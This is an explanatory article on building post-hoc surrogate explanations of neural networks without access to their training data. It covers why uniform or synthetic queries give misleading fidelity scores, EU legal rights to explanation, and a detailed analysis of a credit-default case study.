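# Explaining a Trained Model Without Its Training Data: Why Synthetic Queries Often Fail and What Can Replace Them

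## What it means to explain a model whose training data are missing

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from past examples. A lender that wants to predict which borrowers will repay might start with the records of ten thousand old loans, each listing a few facts about the borrower and whether they repaid. A training program adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes reasonably well. The lender can then lock away or destroy the records, because it needs only the formula to assess new applicants.

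Many such models are neural networks, which have thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, few of which mean anything to a reader. People who use a model, regulate it or are affected by its decisions therefore often want a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of how the model decides that is produced after training and without changing the model. The usual ways of producing one rely on the training data or very similar data, which is a problem when the person who has to explain the model cannot get either.

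### A small loan model

Suppose a lender's network takes two inputs, an applicant's monthly income and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year, and returns either "approve" or "refuse". Call the network *f* and an applicant *x*, so *f*(*x*) is the network's answer. A *query* is an input that someone gives the model to record its answer.

A *local* explanation covers one answer. Suppose the network refuses Maria, who earns €1,900 a month and has missed three payments. A local explanation might be that it would have approved her if she had missed only one. A *global* explanation covers the network's behaviour across all applicants. It often takes the form of a *surrogate*, a simple model *g* that imitates *f*. One popular surrogate is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. A tree for the loan network might first check whether the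 applicant has missed two or more payments, and refuse if so. If not, it would check whether the applicant's income is below €1,500, and refuse if so and approve otherwise.

Anyone can work through that tree with a pencil. Whether it describes the network is another matter, and the usual measure is *fidelity*, the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which surrogate and model give the same answer:

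Fidelity under *D* = probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), when *x* comes from *D*.

If the tree and the network agree on 930 of 1,000 past borrowers, fidelity is 0.93 for borrowers like those. The same tree and network could score 0.6 on a different population, so a fidelity figure means little without the distribution it was measured on. The two distributions that matter most are the *data distribution*, P, which is how often each kind of applicant occurs among the real cases, and the *query distribution*, Q, which is how often each kind occurs among the queries.

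*Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) calls surrogates "usually approximate, low-fidelity explainers" and advises pairing them with methods that work on the trained model directly, such as partial dependence plots, which show how the model's average output changes as one input changes. This advice is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing data, because each plot averages the output over a set of records. In the paper's demonstration, the plots and the surrogate tree both use the same validation data.

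### The standard procedure

*Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) describes how practitioners normally build a global surrogate. For the loan network, this takes four steps.

1. **Collect inputs.** The explainer assembles a set of applicants to submit to the network. *This step normally uses the training records, or others from the same source.*
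2. **Record the answers.** The network labels each applicant "approve" or "refuse". *This step needs access to the model and no training data.* Whether the borrowers in fact repaid plays no part in it.
3. **Fit the simple model.** An algorithm picks the questions and cut-off points that reproduce the recorded answers as often as possible. *Training data enter indirectly:* a cut-off such as €1,500 depends on which incomes the explainer happened to submit.
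4. **Measure agreement.** The explainer runs tree and network side by side on cases that played no part in the fitting, and counts the matches. *This step normally uses real records again.*

Step 3 maximises fidelity under Q, but a reader of the explanation cares mostly about fidelity under P. The two are nearly the same when the queries are real records. An explainer without records has to invent applicants, and these *synthetic inputs* may fall mostly where there are few real applicants.

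The damage to step 4 is easier to overlook and arguably worse. Someone who generates the test cases by the same rule as the fitting cases will only measure fidelity under Q again, and may get an excellent score. Marton and colleagues point out, for a network that predicts credit-card default, that fidelity on real clients would expose a bad surrogate but cannot be computed without the clients' data.

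### Why the data may be missing

Privacy is the most obvious reason to withhold training data. Loan files describe identifiable people, and a lender cannot pass them to everyone who doubts its model. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on one such dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, "CK" in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that CK could verify an explanation only if the firm also supplied a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the six months before and after her own. But data-protection law also covers the other people on such a list, and the Vienna court had to ask whether their data could go to a judge alone.

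Explanations can themselves reveal personal data. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025), in *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, review attacks that use explanations to work out whether a person's record was in the training set, or to infer a sensitive attribute of someone whose case the model has handled. When they tested defences against attribute inference, the best result cut the risk by about half. A cautious data holder therefore has some reason to limit explanations as well as access to the records.

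Commercial secrecy is a separate ground for withholding information. Dun & Bradstreet argued in the Austrian courts that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more than it already had. The firm withheld the logic of its scoring, and the judgment does not mention a training set. But a lender's loan history could easily qualify as a trade secret under EU law, which covers information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

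Marton and colleagues also list safety concerns but give no example. One example might be a model that screens chemical orders for signs of weapon-making, since its training data could be dangerous to release.

Sometimes the training records no longer exist, and the law can require their deletion. Under an amendment to the EU's AI Act, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers of high-risk systems may in exceptional cases process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but they must delete those data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A developer who complies is left with the corrected model but not the records that would best show what the correction did. The duty covers only the sensitive data, so other training records may survive.

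Finally, a developer may publish only a model's weights. This is common with large language models. Anyone can download and run the model, but the company does not release the training text.

### What EU law gives the person affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the EU read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company cannot satisfy this right by sending a complex formula or a description of every computational step, since neither is concise and intelligible. It may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of local explanation that Maria received above. The right is meant to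 help people understand a decision well enough to contest it.

A company that invokes trade secrecy or third parties' privacy must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The ruling went against an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" mattered in this dispute because what Dun & Bradstreet told CK did not match the assessment behind the refusal. The firm had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. According to the Vienna court, the assessment behind the refusal rated her unable to carry €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the firm would have to explain any such difference. In the terms set out earlier, the explanation CK received failed on the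 one input she cared about, and she could tell only because it clashed so openly with the refusal.

Credit scoring is more complicated because one firm computes the score and another turns the customer away. An earlier ruling, in 2023, addressed this for the German scoring company SCHUFA. According to the legal-news site Mondaq, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the other firm "draws strongly" on it.

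The AI Act adds a second right, against the organisation that uses a high-risk system. Under the current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people are entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, where EU law does not already provide them. Credit assessment is among the high-risk uses, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It is less clear when the right takes effect. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's amendment postpones a chapter that does not contain Article 86 to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 depends on that chapter's rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

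Neither right entitles the affected person to the training data. The company that must give the explanation may well have the data. A supervisory authority can demand the information it needs for its tasks, if the records still exist. An outside expert who wants to check the company's explanation will usually have access to less.

### What an explainer may still hold

The most limited form of access is *black-box access*, which lets someone only submit inputs and see outputs. For the loan network, this means entering invented applicants and recording the outputs. Owners sometimes have reason to restrict even that. Allana and colleagues describe model extraction, an attack in which an outsider builds a working copy of a company's model by querying it with unlabelled data or with no real data at all. This is technically very close to fitting a surrogate, so an owner who sees many queries may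 be unable to tell an auditor from a competitor.

*White-box access*, permission to inspect the weights and internal activity, provides much more information. An explainer with the weights can query the network privately and without limit, and can compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Marton and colleagues use the weights instead of queries, training a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a decision tree. Methods that never query the model being explained are *sample-free*, while those that build on its answers are *sample-based*. The sample-free method still depends on assumptions about the data, because the second network learns its task from many small networks trained on artificial datasets that somebody had to choose.

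Neither kind of access reveals how often each type of applicant occurs, so the explainer needs information from outside the model. The lender might disclose summary statistics, such as a median income of €2,400 and the fact that four in five borrowers missed no payment, or it might release an artificial copy of its records made under privacy protection. These two statistics do not show whether the people who miss payments are also the people with low incomes. Records from elsewhere, such as another bank's customer records or a public register, preserve such connections because they describe real people, but those people may differ from the lender's applicants. For example, a lender to students and a lender to farmers have different applicants.

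Domain knowledge also helps. The number of missed payments must be a whole number and, for one loan with monthly instalments, cannot exceed twelve a year. Such rules remove impossible applicants from the queries, but they do not show how common the possible ones are.

### Agreement with the model and truth about the world

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match the model's, whereas *accuracy* measures how closely predictions match what happened. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose the loan network correctly predicted the outcome for 850 of the 1,000 past borrowers, and the tree agrees with the network on 930. On each of the other 70, either the network or the tree must be right, because there are only two possible answers. If the network is right on all 70, the tree is right on 780 borrowers; if the tree is right on all 70, it is right on 920. For yes-or-no predictions,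 the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the model's by at most one minus the fidelity.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the gap for networks that predict quantities. Fidelity there is an R² score, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a linear formula reproduces. On a set of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. A linear formula that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the real costs scored 0.78. The two formulas differ only in what they were fitted to, so a reader who wanted a simple account of insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and use the second formula. Eshbaugh does not report how much these figures vary over repeated training runs, so the size of the gap may be partly due to chance.

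Fidelity can still be the right target, because Maria wants to know why the lender's network refused her, including any mistakes it made. For example, Hall and colleagues describe a model of credit-card default that relied too heavily on the customer's latest repayment status. It often failed to predict default by people who had just paid on time and payment by people who had just been late. A high-fidelity surrogate should reproduce that fault. But Hall and colleagues recognised it as a fault by comparing the model's predictions with what the customers later did, and an explainer without the records cannot make that comparison.

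In the last experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on Californian house prices from the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then tested it on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but the surrogate predicted real prices less accurately than the network in the middle and more accurately at the top. In the bottom tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289, so the figure from the middle would have been a poor guide to how well the surrogate matched the network there.

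## How uniform queries miss the cases that matter

The simplest way to invent inputs is to pick a random value for each feature between its minimum and maximum, with every value equally likely. These *uniform queries* cover the whole input space evenly, but real cases cluster, sometimes in a very small part of it.

### A case with two features

Suppose a network uses two features, each rescaled from 0 to 1, to predict whether a client will default. It predicts default if both features are below 0.2 and no default otherwise, so the default region is a corner square covering 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of the space. Suppose also that 90 per cent of clients fall in this square, as they might at a firm that buys overdue debts, and the other 10 per cent fall outside it, with each group spread evenly over its region.

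A surrogate that always predicts "no default" disagrees with the network only inside the square, so its fidelity is 96 per cent on uniform queries but 10 per cent on the clients. Anyone who relied on it would believe that the network never predicts default, when it does so for nine clients in ten.

A standard algorithm can easily produce a constant as an explanation, though no competent analyst would offer one. Suppose the algorithm fits a tree with a single split, on whether the first feature is below 0.2. The model predicts "no default" for four-fifths of the uniform queries below that cut-off and for all of those above it, so both branches of the tree end in "no default". Among real clients below the cut-off, the model predicts "default" for 98 per cent. A tree with the same split, fitted to clients, would label that branch "default" and reach a fidelity of 98 per cent on clients and 84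 per cent on uniform queries.

Marton and colleagues saw this happen with a network they trained on artificial data with two features. Many cases lay in the bottom left corner and almost none at the top right. A tree fitted to the training data matched the network's boundary in the crowded corner. Trees fitted to queries invented under three different sampling rules reproduced the large region at the top but missed the corner. None of the trees fitted to invented queries agreed with the network on more than 36.2 per cent of cases like those in the training data.

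### How far apart the two scores can be

A short calculation limits the gap. Call one minus fidelity the *error*, and write *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for how densely clients and queries lie around an input *x*. The error under P adds up *p*(*x*) over all the inputs on which surrogate and network disagree. Since *p*(*x*) equals *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) times *q*(*x*), and the ratio never exceeds its largest value,

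Error under P ≤ (largest value of *p*/*q*) × error under Q.

Uniform queries have density 1 everywhere in the two-feature space. The clients' density is 0.9 ÷ 0.04 = 22.5 inside the corner square and about 0.1 outside it. The bound is therefore 22.5 × 0.04 = 0.9, which equals the constant surrogate's error on clients. The surrogate reaches the bound because it disagrees with the model only inside the corner square, where the ratio of client density to query density is largest.

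Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a more general inequality, of which this one is a limiting case. Another version uses the average ratio across clients instead of the largest. It bounds the error under P by the square root of the product of that average and the error under Q, which also gives 0.90 in the two-feature case. This version is more useful when a few tiny spots are extremely crowded, because they can greatly raise the maximum while barely changing the average. They also show that their bound is nearly tight. For any surrogate that makes some errors, they construct a population that comes close to the limit by moving probability into the inputs where the surrogate and the model disagree. The debt buyer's clients are an example of such a population.

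Under the bound, a surrogate would need 99.8 per cent fidelity on uniform queries to be guaranteed 95 per cent on these clients. If some clients lie where no query can fall, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### Adding features

The problem is mild with two features. Suppose the data fill a fifth of each feature's range and an explainer sends 10,000 uniform queries.

| Features | Share of the space that holds the data | Queries expected inside it | Largest *p*/*q* |
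|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 400 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 3 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.001 | 9.8 million |

With ten features, only about one in a thousand batches of 10,000 queries would contain even one realistic query. Getting 400 realistic queries would take about 3.9 billion queries in total. If the data are spread evenly within their region, the bound guarantees 95 per cent fidelity on real cases only when the surrogate errs on fewer than about one uniform query in 200 million.

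The calculation is too pessimistic for a model whose output depends on only a few of its inputs. If a ten-feature network applies the rule from the two-feature case and uses only those two features, about 400 of the 10,000 queries still test the rule. The number of useful queries therefore depends on how many features affect the output, which is seldom known in advance.

### Other ways to go wrong

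Low volume is one of four causes of failure. The other three are correlations that the queries ignore, small trees that use their few splits on large empty regions, and model behaviour that training never constrained. Any of these three can cause failure even with only two features.

The first problem is that uniform sampling ignores correlation between features. Suppose clients can have any value from 0 to 1 on each of two features, but a client's two values never differ by more than 0.1. The clients then fill a diagonal band that covers 19 per cent of the square, so 81 per cent of uniform queries land where there are no clients, even if the explainer knows each feature's exact range.

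Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, analyse the same problem in methods that shuffle one column of a dataset to measure how much a model depends on that column. If a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column means querying the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of retired children.

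Such queries can change the explanation. In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 200 cases with two strongly correlated features, of which only the first affected the outcome. The forest's predictions depended mostly on the first feature near the data, but on both features in the corners of the feature space without data. Someone who queried the whole space would conclude that the forest uses the second feature, which is true but matters very little for real cases.

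Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often synthetic inputs fall where real data are sparse, using a criterion set to flag about 10 per cent of real cases. For the radius and perimeter of breast tumours, which almost determine each other, varying the two independently around real cases put 66.4 per cent of the synthetic inputs in sparse regions. Varying them together, with their correlation preserved, cut this to 11.7 per cent. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the figures were 7.5 and 7.3 per cent.

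Ignoring correlation does not always lower fidelity. Burger also fitted local surrogates to a model of US census records, using queries drawn from the real records nearest to each case. Shuffling all the features among those queries raised the average disagreement with the model on real records only slightly, from 0.0064 to 0.0066. But the feature with the largest weight in the explanation changed in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when Burger drew a fresh sample. This was a mild test, because the shuffling stayed within small neighbourhoods and created few odd combinations.

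The size of the tree matters for a different reason. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, set out the formula by which a common tree-building algorithm chooses its questions. For a group of inputs *C*,

Impurity of *C* = (1 − sum of the squared shares of each answer in *C*) × probability of *C*.

A group's impurity is zero when the model gives every input in it the same answer. The algorithm picks the question with the largest *gain*, which is the reduction in total impurity. Each group is weighted by its probability, which under uniform queries is its volume, so a large empty region counts more than a small crowded one.

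Suppose that the network in the two-feature case also answers "default" whenever the first feature exceeds 0.7. Only 3 per cent of clients lie in that strip. On uniform queries, the question that isolates the strip has a gain of 0.373, and the best question about the corner square has a gain of 0.013. Among clients, the gains are 0.0003 and 0.072. A one-question tree fitted to uniform queries therefore describes the strip and misses the square, which again yields 96 per cent fidelity on the queries and 10 per cent on clients. With four questions, the algorithm could reproduce the network exactly from either source. The problem arises because the tree is kept short to make the explanation readable.

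The remaining cause is the model's training, which rewards good answers on the training cases but does not directly constrain answers on inputs unlike them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models several times by the same procedure, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to probe them in other ways. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Those tests covered situations that matter in practice, and models are even less constrained to agree on inputs that never occur in real cases.

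The gap can be close to the data. In an example from *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), the training inputs took only the values 0 and 1. All the networks predicted well at those values, but each behaved differently in between. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that further out, networks built from the common piecewise-linear units extend their outermost linear piece for ever, and their confidence can become arbitrarily high. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) plot two classifiers that have the same test accuracy but make questionable decisions in different places, and warn that explanations of single decisions can rest on such artefacts. A surrogate that reproduces these answers has high fidelity in the empty regions, but it describes behaviour that might disappear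 if the developer retrained the network.

### Why a high score on the queries reveals nothing

The debt buyer might sell a copy of its network to a bank whose clients are spread evenly over the whole square. An explainer who sent the same uniform queries to both firms would get the same answers, fit the same constant surrogate and compute the same fidelity of 96 per cent. But the surrogate would match the network for 96 per cent of the bank's clients and only 10 per cent of the debt buyer's. Because the explainer's evidence is identical, no calculation from it can distinguish the two cases.

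This problem also arises in domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one population and used on another. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) states that accuracy on the new population cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. A standard correction is to weight each example by *p*/*q*, but *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) points out that the true ratio is typically unknown, so researchers have to estimate it. An explainer who knows nothing about P cannot estimate the ratio.

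Looking at where the disagreements lie, instead of just counting them, can still help. In the two-feature case they all fall in one corner, and someone who knows the debt business might recognise that corner as where typical clients fall. Burger recommends scoring regions separately, because the overall error is an average of regional errors, weighted by how many test inputs fall in each region. In one of Burger's experiments with two features, the average squared disagreement was 0.054 overall but 0.109 close to the cases the surrogates were meant to explain, where only 4.3 per cent of the test inputs fell. With ten features this check would probably fail, since no query would land among the clients to reveal the disagreements there.

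Drawing more queries from the same distribution does not necessarily help. A million uniform queries would only measure the 96 per cent more precisely. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their algorithm's tree converges to the tree it would build from unlimited samples of the chosen distribution. If that distribution is uniform, even that tree may describe the strip and miss the square. Marton and colleagues used 10,000 queries for each surrogate and report that adding more did not raise fidelity.

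More queries can help when the only problem is having too few and the surrogate is free to grow, but in the example above each extra feature multiplies the number needed by five. Moving the queries closer to the data is more promising. *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) tested this on a simple two-feature dataset by reshaping uniform queries towards the true distribution. As the queries became more like the real data, the surrogates became more like those fitted to it.

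### Whether only crowded regions matter

We have assumed so far that an explanation should be judged on real cases in proportion to how often they occur. Marton and colleagues defend this view. They define a *reasonable explanation* as one that matches the model's boundary above all where many cases lie. A mismatch where cases are scarce matters less because, they argue, people care little about what a model does with inputs that never occur in reality. This standard is right for someone who wants to know how a lender's network treats its clients, but it is less suitable for some other purposes.

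One objection to weighting by density is that it can hide failures on rare inputs where a mistake would be dangerous, just as uniform sampling hid the corner square. A model that recommends drug doses might meet a lethal interaction in one patient in a thousand, and a surrogate that leaves the interaction out can still score 99.9 per cent for fidelity on real patients. The remedy is to report fidelity separately for each group that matters, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend for testing a model's performance. The same applies to an individual such as Maria, who has as much interest in a correct explanation as any other applicant, even if few resemble her.

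Populations also change. If a lender to farmers starts lending to students, the crowded regions of its old data are a poor guide to its new clients, and a surrogate that fits those regions perfectly may fail. One hedge is to draw half the queries from P and half uniformly. Then *q* is everywhere at least half of *p*, so the error on existing clients is at most twice the error on the queries. The same bound holds for the error on uniform inputs. This protects against moderate changes, but making the mixture requires knowing P.

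Density weighting is least relevant to verification. A regulator may want to know that no input produces a forbidden answer, perhaps because fraudsters will search for unusual inputs that do. In that case, it doesn't matter how common an input was among past clients. Burger accepts that a study may deliberately use unrealistic inputs, for example to test robustness, as long as the researchers disclose this.

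Uniform queries are still a weak form of verification. If 10,000 of them produce no forbidden answers, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that such answers occupy less than about 0.03 per cent of the space. In the ten-feature example, the entire client population occupies only 0.00001 per cent, so a model could give every client a forbidden answer and still pass the test. Proving that there are no forbidden answers would require a mathematical analysis of the network, which usually requires access to its weights.

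Each of these purposes calls for a different distribution from P, or for no distribution at all, and only seldom for the uniform one.

### When uniform queries are enough

Uniform queries work when the surrogate agrees with the model on every input, because the error under Q is then zero and so is the error bound, for any finite ratio. To achieve this, the explainer needs queries that cover all of the model's behaviour and a surrogate that can reproduce it. This is realistic with few features and a simple model. In the original two-feature case, a tree with two questions captures the rule completely, and 10,000 uniform queries would place its cut-offs to within roughly a thousandth.

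*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) explains a general version of this result from statistics. When a family of formulas contains the true one, a good estimate of the true formula's parameters from one population can also keep the error low on another. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, linear models ranked the features correctly even when two of them were strongly correlated, while random forests and neural networks overrated the correlated pair.

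The guarantee no longer holds when the surrogate must come from a class that is too simple. *Domain adaptation-can quantity compensate for quality?* (2012) proves that, in some settings where the learner must choose from a fixed class, any learner needs data from the target population. Trees with a strict limit on length form such a class.

A flexible model that approximates a curved function with flat pieces also needs many more pieces as the number of features grows. Rocha and colleagues estimate that keeping the error within 0.01 across the whole space takes on the order of 100 pieces with two features and 10 billion with ten.

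The pattern is less consistent on real data. Marton and colleagues used uniform queries to fit surrogates to networks for eight datasets, then measured fidelity on real records. Ordinary decision trees averaged 72.8 per cent, and *soft* trees, in which each question combines all the features, averaged 82.8 per cent. Soft trees raised fidelity from 39.4 to 100 per cent and from 37.9 to 97.5 per cent on two breast-cancer datasets, but lowered it for credit-card clients and, from 71.9 to 43.3 per cent, for cervical-cancer records. The number of features was a poor guide to fidelity, since a housing-loan dataset with 16 features gave 96.9 per cent with an ordinary tree and 100 per cent with a soft one. Someone explaining a network without the records would not have known which of these results to expect, and a soft tree that combines 16 features in every question is much harder to read than the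 ordinary tree it replaces.

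## A credit-default network explained by random queries

Marton and colleagues looked closely at one surrogate from these tests, a decision tree meant to explain a network that predicts credit-card default. The network was trained on the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), a set of records on 30,000 clients in Taiwan. Because the records are public, the researchers could explain the network as if they lacked the records, then use them to check the explanation.

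Each record has 23 features. Five are the client's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age. The rest give, for each month from April to September 2005, how far behind the client was with repayments, the bill amount and the amount paid. The network has a single layer of 128 hidden units and predicts whether the client will default in October. Its predictions are correct for 78.3 per cent of the test clients, but predicting that nobody will default would be correct for 77.9 per cent of all the clients. Other models do only slightly better on these data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models, each made of many decision trees, and got a median accuracy of 79.5 per cent.

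Marton and colleagues queried the network with 10,000 invented clients. For each feature, their program picked one of five common families of distribution at random, such as uniform or normal, and gave it two random settings. It then drew some values under each setting and rescaled them all to between 0 and 1, the range of the network's real inputs. These are called *mixed* queries here. A standard algorithm then fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs, with at most three questions on any path.

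### Following the tree

The first question is whether the client paid more than 373,000 Taiwan dollars in April 2005, six months before the predicted month. (This payment was made in the previous month according to the paper's introduction, but six months earlier according to its detailed case study.) If the client did, every path ends in "no default". Only 6 of the 30,000 clients paid more than that.

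Such a payment is unusual. In Lin and Wang's summary statistics, the median payment that April was 1,500 dollars, three-quarters of the clients paid 4,000 or less, and the largest payment was 528,666. On the 0-to-1 scale, the cut-off is 0.71 and three-quarters of the clients are below 0.008. Uniform queries would have put 29 per cent of the invented clients above the cut-off and fewer than 1 per cent in the range that holds three-quarters of the real ones.

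Among the clients who paid less than 373,000, 29,928 end in a single leaf, which predicts "default". Across the whole dataset, the tree predicts "no default" for only seven clients: the six large payers and one other.

Marton and colleagues object that the rule about large payments leaves out whether the client has fallen behind before. The criticism is fair, but the rule was right about the six people it covers, none of whom defaulted. The more serious error is in the crowded leaf, where the tree predicts "default" because the network did so for most of the invented clients in that region. The real clients occupy a small part of the region, and there the network usually predicts "no default".

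The tree agreed with the network on 82.7 per cent of the queries but on only 25.3 per cent of real clients. Someone explaining the network without the client records would have seen only the higher figure, and might have told a regulator that the network predicts default for almost everyone except people who once made a very large payment.

This tree was unusually bad. In ten repetitions, each with newly chosen distributions, trees fitted to mixed queries averaged 69.16 per cent on real clients, with a standard deviation of 17.58 points. The published tree is about two and a half standard deviations below that average. Someone explaining the model could also repeat the procedure, and would probably notice that the trees conflict. That would be a useful warning, but it would not show which tree to trust.

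### Comparison with a constant answer

Trees fitted to uniform queries have a much higher average fidelity to the same network, 74.76 per cent on real clients, but a short calculation from the paper's figures shows that this score is unimpressive.

The failed tree predicts "default" for almost every client, so it agrees with the network almost exactly when the network predicts "default". The network must therefore predict "default" for about 25.3 per cent of clients and "no default" for the other 74.7 per cent. A surrogate that always predicted "no default" would score about 74.7 per cent without querying the network at all. The 2022 preprint by Marton and colleagues supports this inference. One type of surrogate scored exactly 74.73 per cent in all ten repetitions, and another scored 25.27 per cent. These scores add up to 100, as they should if each surrogate gave every client the same answer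 and the two answers were opposite.

The uniform-query trees beat the constant prediction by 0.03 percentage points, or about one client in a test set of 3,000. Their scores barely varied between repetitions, so most of the trees probably predicted "no default" for nearly every client. Even the paper's own method, which uses the network's weights instead of querying it, produced a tree that scored only 75.8 per cent.

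Burger proposes a measure that makes this comparison routine:

Skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the model ÷ reference's disagreement with the model).

The reference can be any simple predictor, such as a constant. Skill is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one as good as the reference and negative for a worse one. Burger applies the formula to squared differences between probabilities. For yes-or-no answers, the average squared difference is the share of disagreements. With "no default" as the reference, the uniform-query trees have a skill of about 0.001 and the failed tree about −1.95.

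Another remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each answer the model gives, as *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, describes for unbalanced data. The failed tree matches the network on nearly all the clients for whom the network predicts "default" and on almost none of the others. The constant answer "no default" does the reverse. Averaged across the two answers, each scores about 50 per cent, so choosing the more common answer does not raise the score. Overall agreement is still a common measure, although *DeforestVis* (2023), which presents a tool for building surrogates, concedes that it may be inadequate when the data are unbalanced.

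The constant is a baseline for comparison and can't replace the missing data. Choosing the right constant requires knowing which answer the network gives more often to real cases. For credit cards, "no default" is a reasonable guess because most people pay their bills. The right guess is less obvious for a tumour classifier used at an unknown hospital.

### Soft decision trees

The soft trees in these tests follow a design from Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each question has a weight for every feature, plus a constant called the bias, and produces a probability instead of a firm left or right:

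Probability of going right = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Suppose there are two features, each with weight 4, and the bias is −2. A case with values 0.1 and 0.2 gives *z* = −0.8 and goes right with probability 0.31. A case with 0.5 and 0.5 gives *z* = 2 and goes right with probability 0.88. The two directions are equally likely where the features add up to 0.5, a slanted line across the square. An ordinary tree can only cut parallel to the sides, so it would have to approximate the line with a staircase. Each leaf of a soft tree holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers. Marton and colleagues, like Frosst and Hinton, take the prediction from the leaf the case is most likely to reach.

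A soft tree with three levels and 23 features has seven questions, with 168 weights and biases in total. An ordinary tree of the same size has seven questions that each use one feature and one cut-off.

Frosst and Hinton trained their soft trees on the network's own training examples and did not design them for cases where those examples are missing. If more inputs were needed, they suggested generating them from a distribution close to that of the training data. On images of handwritten digits, a soft tree trained partly on a network's answers classified 96.76 per cent correctly, compared with 94.45 per cent for one trained on the true labels alone and 99.21 per cent for the network.

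### Results on all eight datasets

The table gives the average percentage fidelity on real records over ten repetitions. Marton and colleagues tried mixed, uniform and *normal* queries. The normal queries were drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The "constant" column is calculated from the published scores and is not in the paper.

| Dataset (features) | Constant | Ordinary, mixed | Ordinary, uniform | Ordinary, normal | Soft, mixed | Soft, uniform | Soft, normal |
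|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers (9) | 60.67 | 71.12 | 86.07 | 86.29 | 88.31 | 92.47 | 92.81 |
| Medical insurance (9) | about 53 | 88.12 | 89.47 | 90.75 | 79.25 | 91.20 | 78.50 |
| Breast cancer, original (9) | 68.12 | 83.62 | 39.42 | 31.88 | 96.67 | 100.00 | 31.88 |
| Breast cancer, diagnostic (10) | 71.43 | 56.43 | 37.86 | 33.39 | 84.82 | 97.50 | 28.57 |
| Heart disease (13) | 60.00 | 74.67 | 85.67 | 80.33 | 90.67 | 99.33 | 60.00 |
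| Cervical cancer (15) | 84.71 | 65.41 | 71.88 | 60.82 | 58.35 | 43.29 | 25.76 |
| Housing loans (16) | 86.89 | 77.05 | 96.89 | 59.84 | 50.82 | 100.00 | 17.21 |
| Credit-card default (23) | 74.73 | 69.16 | 74.76 | 34.33 | 59.86 | 38.77 | 75.40 |
| **Mean** | about 70 | 73.20 | 72.75 | 59.70 | 76.09 | 82.82 | 51.27 |

Most of the constants come from the same reasoning as for the credit-card clients. When ten surrogates fitted to ten sets of queries all get the same score below 100, they are almost certainly all giving one fixed answer, and the opposite answer would score 100 minus that score. For the Titanic passengers, the evidence is two scores in the preprint that add up to 100. For medical insurance, the only evidence is that the two outcomes are nearly evenly split and the network is highly accurate.

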